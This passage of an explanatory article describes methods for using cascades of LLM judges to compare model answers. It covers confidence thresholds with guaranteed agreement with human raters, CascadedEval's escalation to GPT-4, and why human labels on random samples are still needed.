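For example, 20 disagreements on 200 pairs give an observed rate of 10% and an upper limit of about 13%, so the threshold passes. If a lower threshold admits 300 pairs with 39 disagreements, the observed rate is 13%, but the upper limit is about 16%, so the procedure stops. When Jung and colleagues used the observed rate instead of the upper limit, GPT-4 Turbo met the 85% target in only 54% of 1,000 random splits of Chatbot Arena data.

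To save money, the judges are arranged in a cascade. The small model Mistral 7B judges each pair first. If its confidence is below a set threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and if that model's confidence is below its own threshold, to GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-4 Turbo also falls below its threshold, the pair gets no verdict, and the evaluator can leave it out or send it to a person.

With 500 labelled pairs and a target of 85% agreement with people, the cascade met the target in 91% of the splits, as designed. It decided 63% of the pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo made fewer than a fifth of those decisions. When GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time. On Auto-J's test, where ties make agreement harder, the cascade left 57% of the pairs undecided at a target of 80%.

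The cascade isn't always cheaper than asking GPT-4 Turbo once about every pair. With five simulated raters it cost 2.8 times as much, because simulating five raters means prompting a judge five times. With one simulated rater it cost about a third less than GPT-4 Turbo and still decided 61% of the pairs.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, with 90% probability over the choice of labelled pairs, the judge agrees with the human majority on at least 85% of the pairs it decides. It doesn't apply to the undecided pairs or to any particular verdict.

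Higher targets leave more work for people. Jung and colleagues measured this in a demanding test, where the labelled pairs and the new pairs came from different models:

| Target agreement | Pairs decided | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

People disagreed somewhat more on the undecided pairs, where an average of 82% of raters supported the majority answer, compared with 90% on the decided pairs. People still found many of the undecided pairs fairly clear, so the judge's failure to decide reflects its own limits as well as real ambiguity.

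*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* objects that the method relies on disagreement falling as confidence rises, which may not happen in practice. The paper trains a separate model to estimate confidence. If a judge's most confident verdicts are often wrong, it will fail the test at a high threshold, so the method stops early and leaves most pairs undecided. On the Chatbot Arena data, Mistral 7B as the only judge decided no pairs at the 85% target, even without the safety margin.

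Dorner and colleagues warn that calculating a win rate from only the pairs a judge decides can introduce a new bias if how often the judge decides depends on how well the model did. Suppose a judge decides 630 of 1,000 pairs and A wins 60% of them, while people prefer A in 48% of the other 370. A's overall win rate is then 0.63 × 60% + 0.37 × 48% ≈ 55.6%. People don't have to label all 370, since a random sample is enough to estimate the 48%.

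The 60% win rate on the decided pairs may also be wrong. A guarantee of 85% agreement limits the number of errors, but the errors could all favour the same model and shift the win rate by up to 15 points. For a reliable win rate, the evaluator also needs human labels on a random sample of the decided pairs, and can then use prediction-powered inference to correct the win rate on those pairs.

### CascadedEval

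In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed a simpler cascade called CascadedEval. A fine-tuned judge compares every pair, and GPT-4 re-judges the half on which the fine-tuned judge is least confident. They measure confidence by how strongly the fine-tuned judge concentrates its probability on a few possible next words as it writes its verdict, then subtract the same measure for the base model to isolate the confidence that comes from training as a judge.

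These are the accuracies with Auto-J as the fine-tuned judge:

| Test | Auto-J alone | CascadedEval | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench (safety) | 72.8% | 93.9% | 98.8% |
| JudgeLM's test | 77.8% | 81.1% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM's test | 72.2% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J's test | 53.6% | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Average | 69.1% | 77.2% | 78.9% |

CascadedEval came within two points of GPT-4 on average with half as many GPT-4 calls. Some of its improvement over Auto-J alone requires no measure of confidence, since sending a random half of the pairs to GPT-4 would give an average of about 74.0%, midway between the two judges. Sending the uncertain half instead added about three points to the random-half average, both with Auto-J and with JudgeLM in its place.

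On two of the tests, the combination slightly beat GPT-4 alone, presumably because Auto-J was right on some pairs that GPT-4 would have got wrong. On PandaLM's test, accuracy rose as GPT-4 judged more of the pairs, then fell slightly.

CascadedEval always sends half the pairs to another model. It doesn't send any to people or use human labels to set a threshold for escalation, so it doesn't guarantee agreement with people. On Auto-J's test, it disagreed with the human labels 42% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggested sending the cases with the lowest confidence to human raters, but left this to future work.

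### When the labels no longer match the task

All these methods assume that the labelled pairs resemble the pairs the evaluator applies the result to. A different mix of prompts can break this assumption even if the judge and the models stay the same. For example, on Auto-J's test, GPT-4 matched the human labels much more often on code than on general communication. Error rates or thresholds estimated from the code prompts would be too optimistic for a chatbot that mostly writes emails.

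The cascade's guarantee held when the models were new, but the prompts in that test still came from Chatbot Arena. For a new kind of prompt, the evaluator needs new labels. If only the proportions of the existing kinds have changed, the evaluator may just need to calculate a separate correction for each kind and combine the results in the new proportions. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar approach for groups such as short and long answers.

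A new version of the judge model or a reworded prompt makes the old error rates and thresholds invalid, but the human labels still describe the same answers. As Fiedler notes, the evaluator can run the new judge on the labelled pairs and recalculate without any new human work. If the judge is an online service, it makes sense to repeat this check regularly. Evaluating a new model does require new human work, because prediction-powered inference needs human labels on that model's own answers.

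Another weakness of routing is that nobody checks the confident verdicts. A correction based on labels for randomly chosen pairs accounts for confident errors, because the sample includes them at about their overall rate. But if people label only the pairs on which the judge was unsure, those labels can't be used to estimate its overall error rate. Suppose the judge is right on 90% of the 630 pairs it decides confidently and on 60% of the other 370. Estimating its accuracy from the second group alone would give 60%, when the true figure is 79%.

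Judges share errors, so several of them can agree on a wrong verdict. If people had checked a random 100 of the unanimous verdicts from Kohli's nine judges on MNLI, they would have found about nine errors, enough to show that unanimity didn't justify skipping human review. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 is reassuring, but the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.
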